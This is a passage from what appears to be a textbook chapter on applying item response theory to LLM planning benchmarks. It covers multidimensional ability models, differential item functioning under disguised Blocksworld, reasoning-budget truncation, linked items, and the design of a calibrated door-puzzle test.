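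The first version also reported that the 50 neurons most closely related to each dimension predicted difficulty better than the full layer of 5,120. In the revision, the team selected the neurons without using the test items, and the full layer did better.

A stricter approach would specify the dimensions in advance. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) argues that when analysts extract dimensions from a response matrix and name them afterwards, the dimensions are a product of the analysis and the data can't reject them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) therefore uses both methods on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It extracts between one and ten dimensions from the data, and separately tests models whose dimensions were fixed beforehand. Huang and colleagues wrote their tags before fitting, so they could have tested a model of the second kind by allowing only the four search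 types to depend on the second dimension.

A single Rasch ability is therefore probably not enough to describe these models' answers to this mix of questions. It is still unclear whether there are exactly two abilities and whether one can compensate for the other. The number of abilities found depends heavily on the mix of questions. Debelak and colleagues found that one main factor explained most of people's performance on the Tower of London, but every item in that test required a complete solution.

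### Model size and written reasoning

The two estimated abilities responded differently to larger models and to written reasoning. Huang and colleagues measured this with a regression.

| Change | Effect on operational reasoning (θ₁) | Effect on structural enumeration (θ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of log model size | +2.72 | −0.63 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +4.02 | −0.49 |
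| Scratchpad instead of a direct answer | +2.37 | −0.50 |

An increase of 4.02 in log-odds multiplies the odds of clearing the first hurdle by about 56. If the estimates in the second column are right, neither bigger models nor longer reasoning would help with questions about what can ever happen.

A flat estimate can also mean that the data contain little information about θ₂. Suppose a small model has a 5% chance of clearing the operational hurdle on some item. Raising its chance on the structural hurdle from 50% to 90% would lift its success rate only from 2.5% to 4.5%, so the improvement would be hard to detect from its answers. Validation, progression and justification questions are so easy on the second dimension that they also provide little information about it.

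Action reachability has the opposite problem, because almost every respondent fails it. In Kokel and colleagues' tests of 15 models, the best score was 13%, and many of the correct answers needed no enumeration. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None", meaning that every action could become possible, and four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on itself. Most of the information about θ₂ must come from reachability and landmarks, which together have 260 items.

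Kokel and colleagues' results offer an outside check with larger models. The last three models in the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Progression | Next action | Reachability | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 25% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 48% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 55% | 32% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 89% | 80% | 66% | 56% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 79% | 78% | 68% | 49% |
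| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 36% | 24% | 20% |

The Llama results mostly support the claim about size. The larger version, with about 50 times as many parameters, did far better on progression, only slightly better on landmarks and worse on reachability. The OpenAI results count against the claim about written reasoning. The two reasoning models scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on reachability and well above it on landmarks, but their lead on progression was much smaller. They also differ from GPT-4o in ways other than their use of reasoning, so the comparison isn't controlled. DeepSeek R1 is an exception, but Kokel and colleagues limited it to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut its reasoning short.

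Better tools may help with structural questions too. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 27B using the simple scratchpad with the same model using OpenCode, a more capable agent program, on items grouped by their difficulty on the second dimension. With OpenCode, accuracy rose from 93% to 95% in the easiest quarter, from 76% to 83% in the next, from 26% to 40% in the third and from 0% to 7.5% in the hardest. They stress that accuracy in the hardest quarter stayed close to zero, but this is partly because items are placed in that quarter when models fail them. The gains were at least as large in the harder half as in the easier half.

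Huang and colleagues left out proprietary frontier models because of cost and a commitment to open research, and they acknowledge that stronger systems might behave differently. This is a serious gap, because Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner they tested. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. Those tasks require complete plans, so the results don't show how such a model would do on landmarks or reachability. But they make it risky to treat a plateau among models of up to 27 billion parameters as a limit of language models in general.

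### Recognising an answer and producing one

ACPBench also has multiple-choice and yes/no versions of these question types. Huang and colleagues' figures imply the following accuracies for six of them, in order of difficulty on the second dimension.

| Type | Open answer | Multiple choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 93% | 75% | 77% |
| Validation | 71% | 39% | 67% |
| Progression | 72% | 86% | 91% |
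| Reachability | 42% | 74% | 90% |
| Landmarks | 22% | 75% | 83% |
| Action reachability | 8% | 70% | 76% |

The gap in accuracy between yes/no and open answers widens with each row down the table. Huang and colleagues take this as independent evidence for the second dimension, but chance and the 100% ceiling explain some of the widening. Random guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the open ones. At the top of the table, a type with 93% accuracy on open answers can gain at most 7 points from the yes/no format.

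Even so, guessing explains only part of the gap. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% on four-option questions means it knows 60% of the answers. On action reachability, it gets 8% right when it has to produce the answer itself. A multiple-choice planning test would therefore make models look far better on these question types, as Huang and colleagues warn.

The likely reason is that the two formats pose different tasks. A solver given a candidate action only has to check whether that action can ever become possible, while a solver without one has to find such an action among all those in the problem. Changing an item's format can therefore remove a search while the planning problem stays the same.

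Huang and colleagues also tried to help the models search directly, with a prompt that told them to identify landmarks and think about reachability before answering. Compared with ordinary written reasoning, the prompt raised accuracy on the structural types by 5.1 percentage points for the smaller Granite model and 3.3 for the larger one, but it didn't help Gemma. On operational types it lowered accuracy, by 21.3 points for the smaller Gemma model.

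The revision adds a more direct intervention, which gives the model the enumeration. This can separate trouble making the list from trouble using it. The results need careful interpretation, though, because a full list of reachable facts nearly gives away the answer. A model with that list only needs to spot a fact that is missing from it, which is closer to the multiple-choice task than to planning.

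### Plan length and the two dimensions

If either dimension measured how far ahead a model can plan, items from problems with longer plans should be harder on it. In the revised study, the length of the shortest plan correlates at only +0.11 with difficulty on the first dimension and at −0.28 on the second, so items with longer plans tended to be slightly easier on the dimension that supposedly involves searching through possibilities. In the first version, which used the original data, the correlations were +0.08 and −0.05.

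Most of these questions don't ask for a plan, so they can't show that plan length doesn't matter for planning. For five of the eight types, the correct answer doesn't depend on the goal: which actions are possible now, what an action changes, which facts are out of reach, which actions are out of reach, and where a given plan first breaks down. The distance to the goal therefore has no direct bearing on these 650 items. At most, it may be related to something else that does, such as the number of objects.

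Pooling the item types also hides any effect of plan length within a type. An item's difficulty depends largely on its type. The correlation between an item's difficulty and the baseline for its type is 0.87 on the first dimension and 0.83 on the second. If plan length strongly affected the difficulty of the 130 next-action items and no others, its correlation with difficulty across all 1,040 items would still be small.

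The next action type matters most for planning depth. An answer is correct only if the action brings the goal exactly one step closer, so a solver without a shortcut has to look ahead. Yet this type is near the middle of the second dimension (−0.09) and moderately hard on the first (+0.98). Because it draws on both abilities without isolating either, as Huang and colleagues conclude, neither dimension is a scale of look-ahead.

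Kokel and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on a larger set of questions of this type alone. Accuracy generally fell as the distance to the goal grew, as expected if longer problems need more look-ahead. In some domains, including those about a ferry and satellites, accuracy rose again at larger distances, although random guessing was unlikely to succeed there. Distance to the goal measures plan length, not planning depth. For example, a ferry carrying a car should usually take it to its destination, even if many other waiting cars make the full plan long.

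The Monash study gives a reason not to interpret a single ability score from a mixed planning test as a number of steps, though it neither measures planning depth nor shows that depth is unmeasurable. Suppose the noncompensatory model is right, and one AI model clears the operational hurdle 60% of the time and the structural hurdle 90% of the time, while another has the reverse profile. Both succeed on 54% of the items, but the first fails mostly because it misjudges single actions, so more look-ahead would help it little.

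## Shortcuts, reasoning budgets and linked items

Even when it gives each respondent several abilities, an item response model assumes that an item has the same difficulty for everyone, that a respondent's abilities stay the same throughout the test, and that only those abilities link one answer to another. Planning tests can break all three assumptions because AI models solve the same problem by different methods, their ability depends on how much reasoning the tester allows, and many items come from the same generator.

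### One problem, several methods

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on their Blocksworld tasks and found that the model often moved every block to the table, then built the goal towers from the bottom up. Any valid plan counted, so this method solves every task without look-ahead. Another model might search for a plan, recall one from its training data, or write a program that prints the plan, as Lawsen had models do for the Tower of Hanoi. A standard calibration still gives the item one difficulty, whichever method a model uses.

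The result in the response matrix is differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group of respondents than for another group of equal ability. A less able group can have a lower success rate without DIF, so the evaluator matches the groups on other items, called anchors, and checks whether a gap remains on the item in question.

PlanBench's disguised version of Blocksworld, usually called Mystery Blocksworld, is well suited to this check because it renames the actions and facts but keeps the rules. A disguised problem therefore has the same legal moves and the same shortest plans as the plain one. Corrêa and colleagues disguised their own, harder tasks similarly, replacing all the names with random strings. The table shows how many of the 45 Blocksworld tasks each solver completed.

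| Solver | Plain | Disguised | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | −0.3 |
| Best conventional planner | 29 | 29 | 0 |

The disguise clearly lowered the log odds of success by different amounts for different models. If it had made every task harder by a fixed amount, the drop would have been roughly the same for all of them. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are closely matched on the plain tasks, but GPT-5 solved four times as many disguised ones, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. A proper DIF analysis compares groups, so it would need many models of each type, but this is the pattern it is designed to detect.

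Converting these drops into planning steps would be a mistake, because the disguise adds no moves to the plan. In the invented formula used earlier, each extra move added 0.5 to an item's difficulty, so the disguise would seem to add almost five moves for DeepSeek-R1 and about two for GPT-5.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, applied the disguise gradually. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and fact names replaced. Its success rates were 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40%. The model never refused to answer, but renaming led to more plans with malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold. With only 40 problems, the 95% intervals for no renaming and full renaming overlap slightly. A paired test would use the data better because both conditions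 used the same problems. It would count the problems the model solved only without renaming and those it solved only with full renaming.

Disguising a domain doesn't guarantee that a model plans from the rules alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its strong results, because its total fell by seven tasks in both groups when the domains were disguised, from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't.

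Translation is another change of wording that leaves the problem intact. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested its effects item by item. In one of their two benchmarks, 102 language models answered the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. The analysis had four steps:

1. Fit a Rasch model to each language separately.
2. Choose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages.
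3. Use the anchors to align each language's scale with the English one.
4. Flag any other item whose remaining shift in difficulty is too large to be chance, after correcting for the number of items tested.

The instability came from particular items rather than whole languages. Between two languages, difficulty rankings correlated at 0.50 on average, but discrimination rankings at only about 0.10. A short planning test built from items with high discrimination might therefore lose its advantage when the names change. The anchors are the method's weak point, because Dhar and colleagues used the same data to choose these stable items and to test the others.

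When an evaluator finds DIF in an item, the usual repairs are to drop the item or give it a separate difficulty for each group. In a planning test, the evaluator can also keep both versions of every problem and estimate how much the disguise lowers each model's performance. Comparing whole model families this way would be an obvious next step, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls such work "still nascent".

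### Odd patterns and hidden groups

A DIF analysis needs groups that the evaluator can name in advance. Person-fit statistics instead measure how surprising a single respondent's answers are given its ability. If two respondents each solve two of the four toy Blocksworld items, which have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, the Rasch model gives both an ability of 0.5. But a respondent with that ability is 55 times as likely to solve only the two easiest items as to solve only the two hardest.

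A common person-fit statistic takes the squared gap between each answer and its predicted probability, divides it by the variance expected for that item, and averages the results. Values should be around 1. Here the statistic is 0.4 for the respondent who solved the easy items and 3.1 for the one who solved the hard items.

The second respondent might have memorised some long published problems, or the grader might have made mistakes, and the statistic doesn't distinguish these explanations. It also misses any shortcut that works on every item, such as always taking off the top block in the toy test.

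In *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues (2026) fitted two statistical models to the Tower of London results of 343 children aged 9 to 13. The data clearly rejected both models, but both fitted well once the analysis excluded one child who had failed easy problems and solved a much harder one. Removing one outlier among hundreds of children is reasonable, but in a study of 50 AI models, the outlier may be the only one that uses a different method, which is worth knowing.

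Mixture models assume that respondents belong to a few unlabelled classes, each with its own item difficulties, and estimate the classes and difficulties together. Suppose each extra move adds 0.8 to difficulty for respondents that search and 0.1 for respondents that follow a rule. A gap of two units then equals 2.5 moves for the first class and 20 for the second, so no single conversion into moves would suit both.

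In *Understanding planning ability measured by the tower of London*, Koppenol-Gonzalez Marin, Bouwmeester and Boonstra (2010) used a related method, latent class regression, to find four hidden strategy groups among solvers. The groups differed in how long they planned before the first move and in how a problem's features affected them. They also differed in average planning performance, but not significantly in spatial working memory or in inhibition, the ability to suppress an impulsive response. This suggests that strategy itself matters, although the results don't rule out small differences in those two abilities.

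Few AI evaluations have enough respondents for four classes. If 192 models split evenly among the classes, the smallest possible standard error of an item's difficulty estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.29. Because many models are related, a hidden class may also represent a model family rather than a planning method.

### What the sequence of moves reveals

Someone solving a Tower of London problem can plan the whole solution before the first move, or plan part of it, move and plan again. The result looks the same either way, so Brancaccio and colleagues recorded every move. Their final sample had 1,053 people aged 4 to 56, who worked on problems of one to five moves on a tablet. A problem counted as solved only if the person used the minimum number of moves.

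They compared two Markov models, in which the chance of each move depends on the current position but not on the route that led there. Both assume that a person has mastered some problems and not others, and is more likely to move correctly on a mastered problem. In the pre-planning model, the chances for every move depend on whether the person has mastered the original problem. In the interim-planning model, the chances for each move depend on whether the person has mastered the problem that remains at that point.

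Suppose a child has mastered two-move problems but not a certain three-move problem. The chance of a correct move is 95% on a mastered problem and 30% on any other. The pre-planning model gives the child a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, chance of solving the three-move problem. The interim-planning model gives 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 27%, because a correct first move leaves a two-move problem, which the child has mastered.

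Among children aged 4 to 8, only the interim-planning model fitted. From age 14, both models fitted, but the pre-planning model fitted better (AIC 9,526 against 9,620). Consistent with this, the youngest group spent 35% of their time on five-move problems thinking before the first move, while the oldest spent 52%. But average success on the 20 problems that everyone took was between 85% and 92% at all ages, so a response matrix would have shown little difference between people who planned in quite different ways.

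AI evaluators could analyse models' moves in the same way, but a written plan is a poorer record than a person's moves because a reasoning model may do all its planning before it writes the first action. Evaluators would learn more by asking for one move at a time and recording the reasoning before each. The Markov models also have two limits that are harder to avoid. They treat any departure from a shortest solution as a failure, so they can't represent a solver recovering from a mistake, and they need a manageable number of positions. The Tower of London has 36, while ten blocks on a table can form almost 59 million arrangements.

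### When the budget runs out

How well a model plans also depends on how much it is allowed to reason, and developers control this in different ways. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Qwen3's reasoning is interrupted to enforce a budget, while Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that exceed a token budget, which includes tool calls. A model trained with such a penalty may therefore learn to finish within its budget, while one that is interrupted may stop in the middle of a plan.

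An unfinished answer usually gets a 0 in the response matrix, the same as a bad plan. Suppose a model would solve 90% of problems of any length if it could finish, and its median reasoning length is 500 tokens per planning step. Suppose also that reasoning lengths vary around the median with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale, and that long answers are as likely to be right as short ones. The table shows the effect of two token limits.

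| Planning steps | Median tokens needed | Success, limit of 10,240 | Success, limit of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 83% | 90% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 47% | 90% |
| 40 | 20,000 | 8% | 89% |

With the lower limit, the model seems unable to plan much beyond 20 steps, although the number of steps does not affect how well it plans.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solved Mystery Blocksworld problems, far more than when it solved plain ones. A limit of 10,240 tokens would turn most of those successes into failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole allowance of 65,536 tokens on the disguised tasks of Corrêa and colleagues.

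To test for truncation, an evaluator can count the failures that end at the limit and rerun those items with a higher limit. If rerunning them takes too much compute, the evaluator should at least record these answers as unfinished instead of wrong. Leaving them out of the fit would overstate the model's ability, because the longest answers tend to be on hard problems.

Huang and colleagues give each budget its own row in the response matrix, which shows directly how ability changes with the budget. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort with all other settings fixed, which would give six respondents. But the Rasch model then assumes that a larger budget multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. In the table, the higher limit multiplies the odds by less than 2 at ten steps and by more than 90 at forty. Evaluators can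 detect this uneven effect with a DIF analysis that compares budgets as groups.

### Reasoning length as evidence of ability

Computerised exams record how long people take on each item, and psychometricians use the times to improve ability estimates and spot careless answers. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) describes van der Linden's 2007 framework, which combines an IRT model of accuracy with a model that predicts response time from the person's speed and the item's time intensity. The framework allows speed and ability to be correlated. Unlike diffusion and race models, it does not specify how the person arrives at an answer. In a race model, for example, each possible response has its own process with its own finishing time.

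Seconds are less useful for AI models, because they depend on hardware and server load. Jo and Wilson suggest using reasoning tokens or computation instead, with an extra term for technical influences on the count. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, developed a version of van der Linden's model, called LaRT, that uses token counts:

P = Φ(a(θ − b))

log T = ω − φτ + ε

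Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as σ. T is the number of reasoning tokens, τ is the respondent's speed, ω is the reasoning length the item tends to require, φ is how strongly length depends on speed, and ε is noise. The fit also estimates ρ, the correlation between ability θ and speed τ.

Xu and colleagues fitted LaRT to four sets of competition mathematics problems. Their 138 respondents came from more than 80 open models under two prompting styles. More able models tended to write more, especially on the harder sets. Taking length into account reduced the average error in predicting withheld answers from 0.27 to 0.18.

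The improvement comes from treating long reasoning as a sign of ability. If ρ is −0.8, as in the LaRT simulations, a model whose speed is one standard deviation below average has an expected ability of 0.8 before the evaluator considers its answers, and one whose speed is one standard deviation above average has an expected ability of −0.8.

Accounting for reasoning length can change rankings. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, one version of Qwen3-30B solved 15 problems with an average of 5,168 tokens, and another solved 14 with 5,922. Ordinary IRT ranked the first version higher, while LaRT ranked the second higher. Qwen3-32B also solved 14 and used 8,333 tokens, but it stayed below both versions under LaRT, so longer reasoning doesn't always lead to a higher LaRT ranking.

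On a planning test, the adjustment could easily shift scores in the wrong direction, giving a model that finds a plan with little search less credit than one that needs a long search to find the same plan. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get the answer wrong, which conflicts with using a single correlation for all models.

Their formula also has no term for reasoning that the token limit cuts off. They set the limit at 10,240 tokens and consider this generous because the reference solutions in one benchmark rarely exceed 1,000. But a reference solution leaves out the false starts that a solver may need to make before finding it.

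ω measures how much reasoning an item requires, which can differ from the number of steps in its solution. The disguised problems have the same shortest plans as the plain ones, yet both QwQ-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on them. A long solution that follows a simple rule may also take many tokens just to write out. Treating a model at each reasoning budget as a separate respondent is therefore the safer way to estimate planning ability, and token counts are most useful for finding unfinished answers.

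### Items that succeed and fail together

Items from the same generator often violate local independence, because a model that misunderstands one problem's format will probably misunderstand the rest. Psychometricians call such a group of items a testlet and add a term to the Rasch model for it:

P = σ(θ + γ − b)

Here γ is the respondent's advantage or disadvantage on that group of items. For example, a model that has practised Blocksworld has a positive γ on all the Blocksworld items.

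Ignoring γ makes the error bars too narrow. If a test has N items in G equal groups, all close to the respondent's level, the standard error of ability is roughly

√(4/N + s²/G)

where s is the standard deviation of γ. The usual formula leaves out the second term. The table uses s = 0.8.

| Generators | Items from each | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
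| 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With five generators and 100 items, two models whose abilities differ by 0.6 would seem to be about two standard errors apart, but the real standard error is about twice as large, so they are only about one apart. Using more generators reduces this larger error, while producing ten times as many items from the same generators barely changes it. If the evaluator cares only about the five domains in the test, γ is part of what the test should measure and the smaller error is correct. The larger error applies to claims about planning in general.

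The published PlanBench results of Valmeekam and colleagues form a matrix of 11,076 items and 42 respondents, but the items are linked because they come from a handful of domains, some of which are disguised copies of others. The matrix also includes runs in which a model tried a problem again after receiving feedback, and these second attempts are not new items.

To detect links, an evaluator can fit the IRT model, subtract the predicted probability from each answer and correlate the residuals for every pair of items. Clearly higher correlations between items from the same generator than between items from different generators suggest group effects. The evaluator can then fit the testlet model or use a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups and recalculates the result each time. Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap for several wordings of the same question. The method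 works poorly with only a few groups, such as five generators.

Repeated runs are an extreme case of linked results. If five runs on the same item have a correlation of 0.8, then 200 items with five runs each give 1,000 results but only as much information as 238 independent ones. Subtasks can be even more closely linked, because when one starts from the result of another, a single mistake can make both fail. The evaluator should either start each subtask from a correct position or score the whole chain as one item.

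Items can also compete for a shared reasoning budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models answered exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with one budget for the whole exam. In the longest exams, the number of tokens spent on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its difficulty. Later questions got less reasoning because of their position, and spending many tokens on one item left fewer for the others. An evaluator can prevent this by giving each item its own budget in a separate conversation.

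Items can also be linked for reasons unrelated to how the evaluator built the test. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Their method extends the Rasch model by placing language models and items on a map, where a greater distance between a language model and an item means a lower chance of success. Items close together on the map tend to suit the same language models.

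In a task called Navigation, the items formed two clusters, the 145 whose correct answer was "No" and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". A model that tends to answer "No" does better on the first cluster and worse on the second, whatever its skill at the task. The two sets might also differ in content. But across four benchmarks, items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when Luo and colleagues scored the option labels, such as A or B, than when they scored the text of the options. This suggests the scoring method is at least partly responsible.

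When Luo and colleagues excluded the estimated effect of answer category, two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions. The size of these moves depends partly on the choice to give all 41 categories equal weight when centring the effects, even though the categories contain different numbers of items. The same answer-category bias can affect planning tests with yes/no questions, such as whether a given plan is valid.

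### When abler models do worse

In all four sets of mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues found a small share of items with near-zero or negative discrimination, and they suggest wrong answer keys or faulty grading as causes. Planning tests in which a program checks each plan should have fewer such items.

More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that maximum effort lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and of GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. An evaluator who treats each budget as a separate respondent shouldn't assume that the largest budget gives the highest ability.

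For planning, the clearest candidate is disguised Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more disguised tasks than Gemini 3 Pro in total across the eight domains (231 against 203), but fewer in Blocksworld (31 against 39). The Blocksworld gap alone is about two standard errors, but it is the largest reversal among 16 comparisons between the two models (eight domains, each plain and disguised), so it may well be due to chance.

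A token limit can cause a reversal even if the items are sound. Suppose one model solves 95% of forty-step problems when it can finish, using a median of 20,000 tokens, and another solves 70% using a median of 5,000. If lengths vary as in the earlier example, a limit of 10,240 tokens reduces the stronger model's success rate to 9% and the weaker one's to 65%. Raising the limit to 65,536 restores the correct order, with success rates of 94% and 70%.

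## Designing a planning test that can be calibrated

A test can tie difficulty to look-ahead only if its designer controls how much look-ahead each item requires. *Validity*, another chapter of AIMS, the Stanford textbook on AI measurement, gives Denny Borsboom's causal definition of a valid test, which requires that the thing being measured exist and that changes in it cause changes in the responses. For planning depth, the designer therefore needs items whose depth can change while everything else stays the same. A puzzle about one-way doors can provide them.

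### A puzzle with adjustable depth

A building has rooms joined by one-way doors, and the solver must pass through exactly 30 doors. Most rooms have a single exit, but the starting room and the rooms ten and twenty doors along the route have several. One of these exits continues the route, and each of the others leads to a dead end after a fixed number of doors. If that number is four, the solver must look four doors ahead to rule out a wrong exit. The prompt lists all the doors in random order, and the rooms have random numbers for names.

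The designer can set four features:

- depth, the number of doors from a fork to the dead end
- plan length, the number of doors on the full route
- breadth, the number of exits at each fork
- description size, the number of doors in the list, which the designer can increase by adding unreachable rooms with the same pattern of forks and dead ends

The stretch between forks must be longer than the depth, or the next fork would give away the right exit. Every item has three forks, so longer plans don't require more decisions. With three exits per fork, guessing succeeds 4% of the time, compared with 33% for a single fork. As with star graphs, the depth assumes that the solver follows links one at a time.

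Setting the features in advance also avoids gaps in the data. Debnath and colleagues generated their problems first and then searched for the shortest plans within a fixed limit. The search found no plan for 37% of their Blocksworld problems, so they had to leave those problems out. They acknowledge that the hardest problems were the most likely to be missing.

### Varying the features separately

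Four features with two values each give 16 possible combinations. Eight of these are enough to separate the features' average effects.

| Item type | Depth | Plan length | Exits per fork | Doors listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 3 | 200 |
| B | 4 | 30 | 3 | 400 |
| C | 2 | 60 | 3 | 400 |
| D | 4 | 60 | 3 | 200 |
| E | 2 | 30 | 6 | 400 |
| F | 4 | 30 | 6 | 200 |
| G | 2 | 60 | 6 | 200 |
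| H | 4 | 60 | 6 | 400 |

To estimate the effect of depth, the evaluator subtracts the average difficulty of A, C, E and G from that of B, D, F and H. Each group has two types with short plans and two with long ones, and is balanced in the same way for exits and doors listed, so the effects of those features cancel out. The evaluator needs all 16 combinations to find out whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether extra depth adds more difficulty when there are more exits.

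Now suppose the designer had raised depth and plan length together, using depths of 2, 4 and 6 with plans of 30, 45 and 60 doors. Each extra step of depth would then come with 7.5 extra doors. A formula that adds 0.75 to difficulty per step of depth would make exactly the same predictions as one that adds 0.1 per door, and no number of respondents could show which was right.

In existing problem sets, these features often vary together. In the "Grand Challenge" of Bohnet and colleagues, the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks all increase together. Another of their sets keeps 12 towers and one target block while the towers grow from 8 blocks each to 1,000, but this also lengthens the description from about 100 blocks to about 12,000. In the Logistics problems of Debnath and colleagues, the number of unmet goals has a rank correlation of 0.97 with plan length. If the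 ordinary (Pearson) correlation were that high, the standard errors of the two features' weights would be about four times as large as if the features were uncorrelated.

Domain can also be confounded with plan length. In the same study, the shortest plans take 7 to 10 actions in the Depot domain and 2 to 5 in Rovers. If a model did worse on Depot problems, the cause could be plan length or something else about the domain.

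*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) points out that the number of possible facts and actions grows polynomially with the number of objects, while the number of candidate plans grows exponentially with plan length. An evaluator who records only "problem size" can't tell whether an item was hard because it had many objects or because it required a long plan.

### Control items

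The most important controls have long plans and a depth of one. In these, every wrong exit leads straight into a room with no way out, so the solver only has to check the next room. If a model solves them at 30 doors but not at 60 or 120, it is losing its place or making copying errors, and its failures on deeper items may have the same cause.

Other controls keep the puzzle and change the wording. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote Blocksworld as a graph, with operations such as detaching and attaching nodes. On problems with one goal block per tower, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for more than 100 goal blocks in the ordinary version. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. But when all the features grew together, it solved larger problems in the graph version than in the ordinary one, although it also started making mistakes earlier. Unfamiliar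 wording therefore doesn't always add a fixed amount of difficulty.

In the door puzzle, the evaluator could replace the words "room" and "door" with meaningless words and give both versions to every model. If the gap between the versions is the same at every depth, the wording shifts the scale without changing the effect of depth. If the gap widens with depth, the estimated effect of depth depends on the wording, and the evaluator should report the two versions separately.

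### Respondents and budgets

A reasonable pool would be 48 models, four sizes from each of 12 families. Adding families would be better than adding sizes, because related models share weaknesses. Each model answers every item under two fixed budgets, one with no written reasoning and one with up to 32,000 tokens of it. Written reasoning probably helps more on deep items than on shallow ones, so the evaluator should calibrate the two budgets separately.

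Depths of 1 to 6 suit the version of the test without written reasoning, since GPT-5.4 beat guessing on star graphs only up to depth 7. Models that can write out their reasoning would probably solve all these items, so the version for them needs much greater depths and longer routes. A pilot with a few weak and strong models would show at which depths some succeed and others fail.

The token limit must also leave room for long plans. In all of Bohnet and colleagues' problem sets, Gemini 3 Pro's successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan. At that rate, a 60-door route takes about 2,800 tokens, well within the limit, but a 700-door route would exceed it even at depth one.

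The evaluator should also run each model several times on a fifth of the items, with small changes to the prompt. The AIMS textbook's *Conclusion* warns that prompt sensitivity is often larger than the differences evaluators claim to detect between models. Repeated runs show how much of an apparent difference in difficulty is noise from prompt changes.

### Anchor items

The zero point of an ability scale depends on which models took the test, so later versions need anchor items, repeated unchanged from the first version, to link the scales. Suppose 60 anchors have an average difficulty of −0.4 in the first calibration and −1.3 in a later one with stronger models. The evaluator would add 0.9 to every new difficulty and ability to put them on the old scale. The anchors should cover all depths so the evaluator can see whether deep items have become easier relative to shallow ones.

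Anchors should stay private because they can leak into training data, which would corrupt the link between test versions. Each new version should also include fresh items with the same features as the anchors. If the anchors have become easier than these fresh items, models have probably seen the anchors.

*Item Specification vs. Item Banking* argues that a test-maker with an algorithm for writing items of any desired difficulty doesn't need a stored bank, which removes the risk of leaks. That would work for the door puzzle only while the difficulty formula holds. A new generation of models might learn a shortcut that makes depth irrelevant, so some anchors are worth keeping.

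### Predicting unseen depths and domains

The model to fit is the linear logistic test model with item errors:

b = domain constant + weight × depth + item error

The evaluator compares the depth-based formula with two alternatives, one that uses plan length instead of depth and one that uses description size. If breadth or another feature also matters, it belongs in the formula alongside depth.

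The decisive check is whether the formula predicts the difficulty of items at depths and in domains it wasn't fitted to, since a good fit to the calibration items isn't enough. Many published checks are easier. In AIMS's *Terminal-Bench*, a Rasch analysis of 192 respondents on 89 command-line tasks, the fitted model predicts a random fifth of the answers as well as it fits the rest. But the fit included other answers to the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model could predict a new task's difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues call prediction for new items from familiar tasks interpolation and prediction for unfamiliar tasks extrapolation, and a depth scale has to pass a test of extrapolation.

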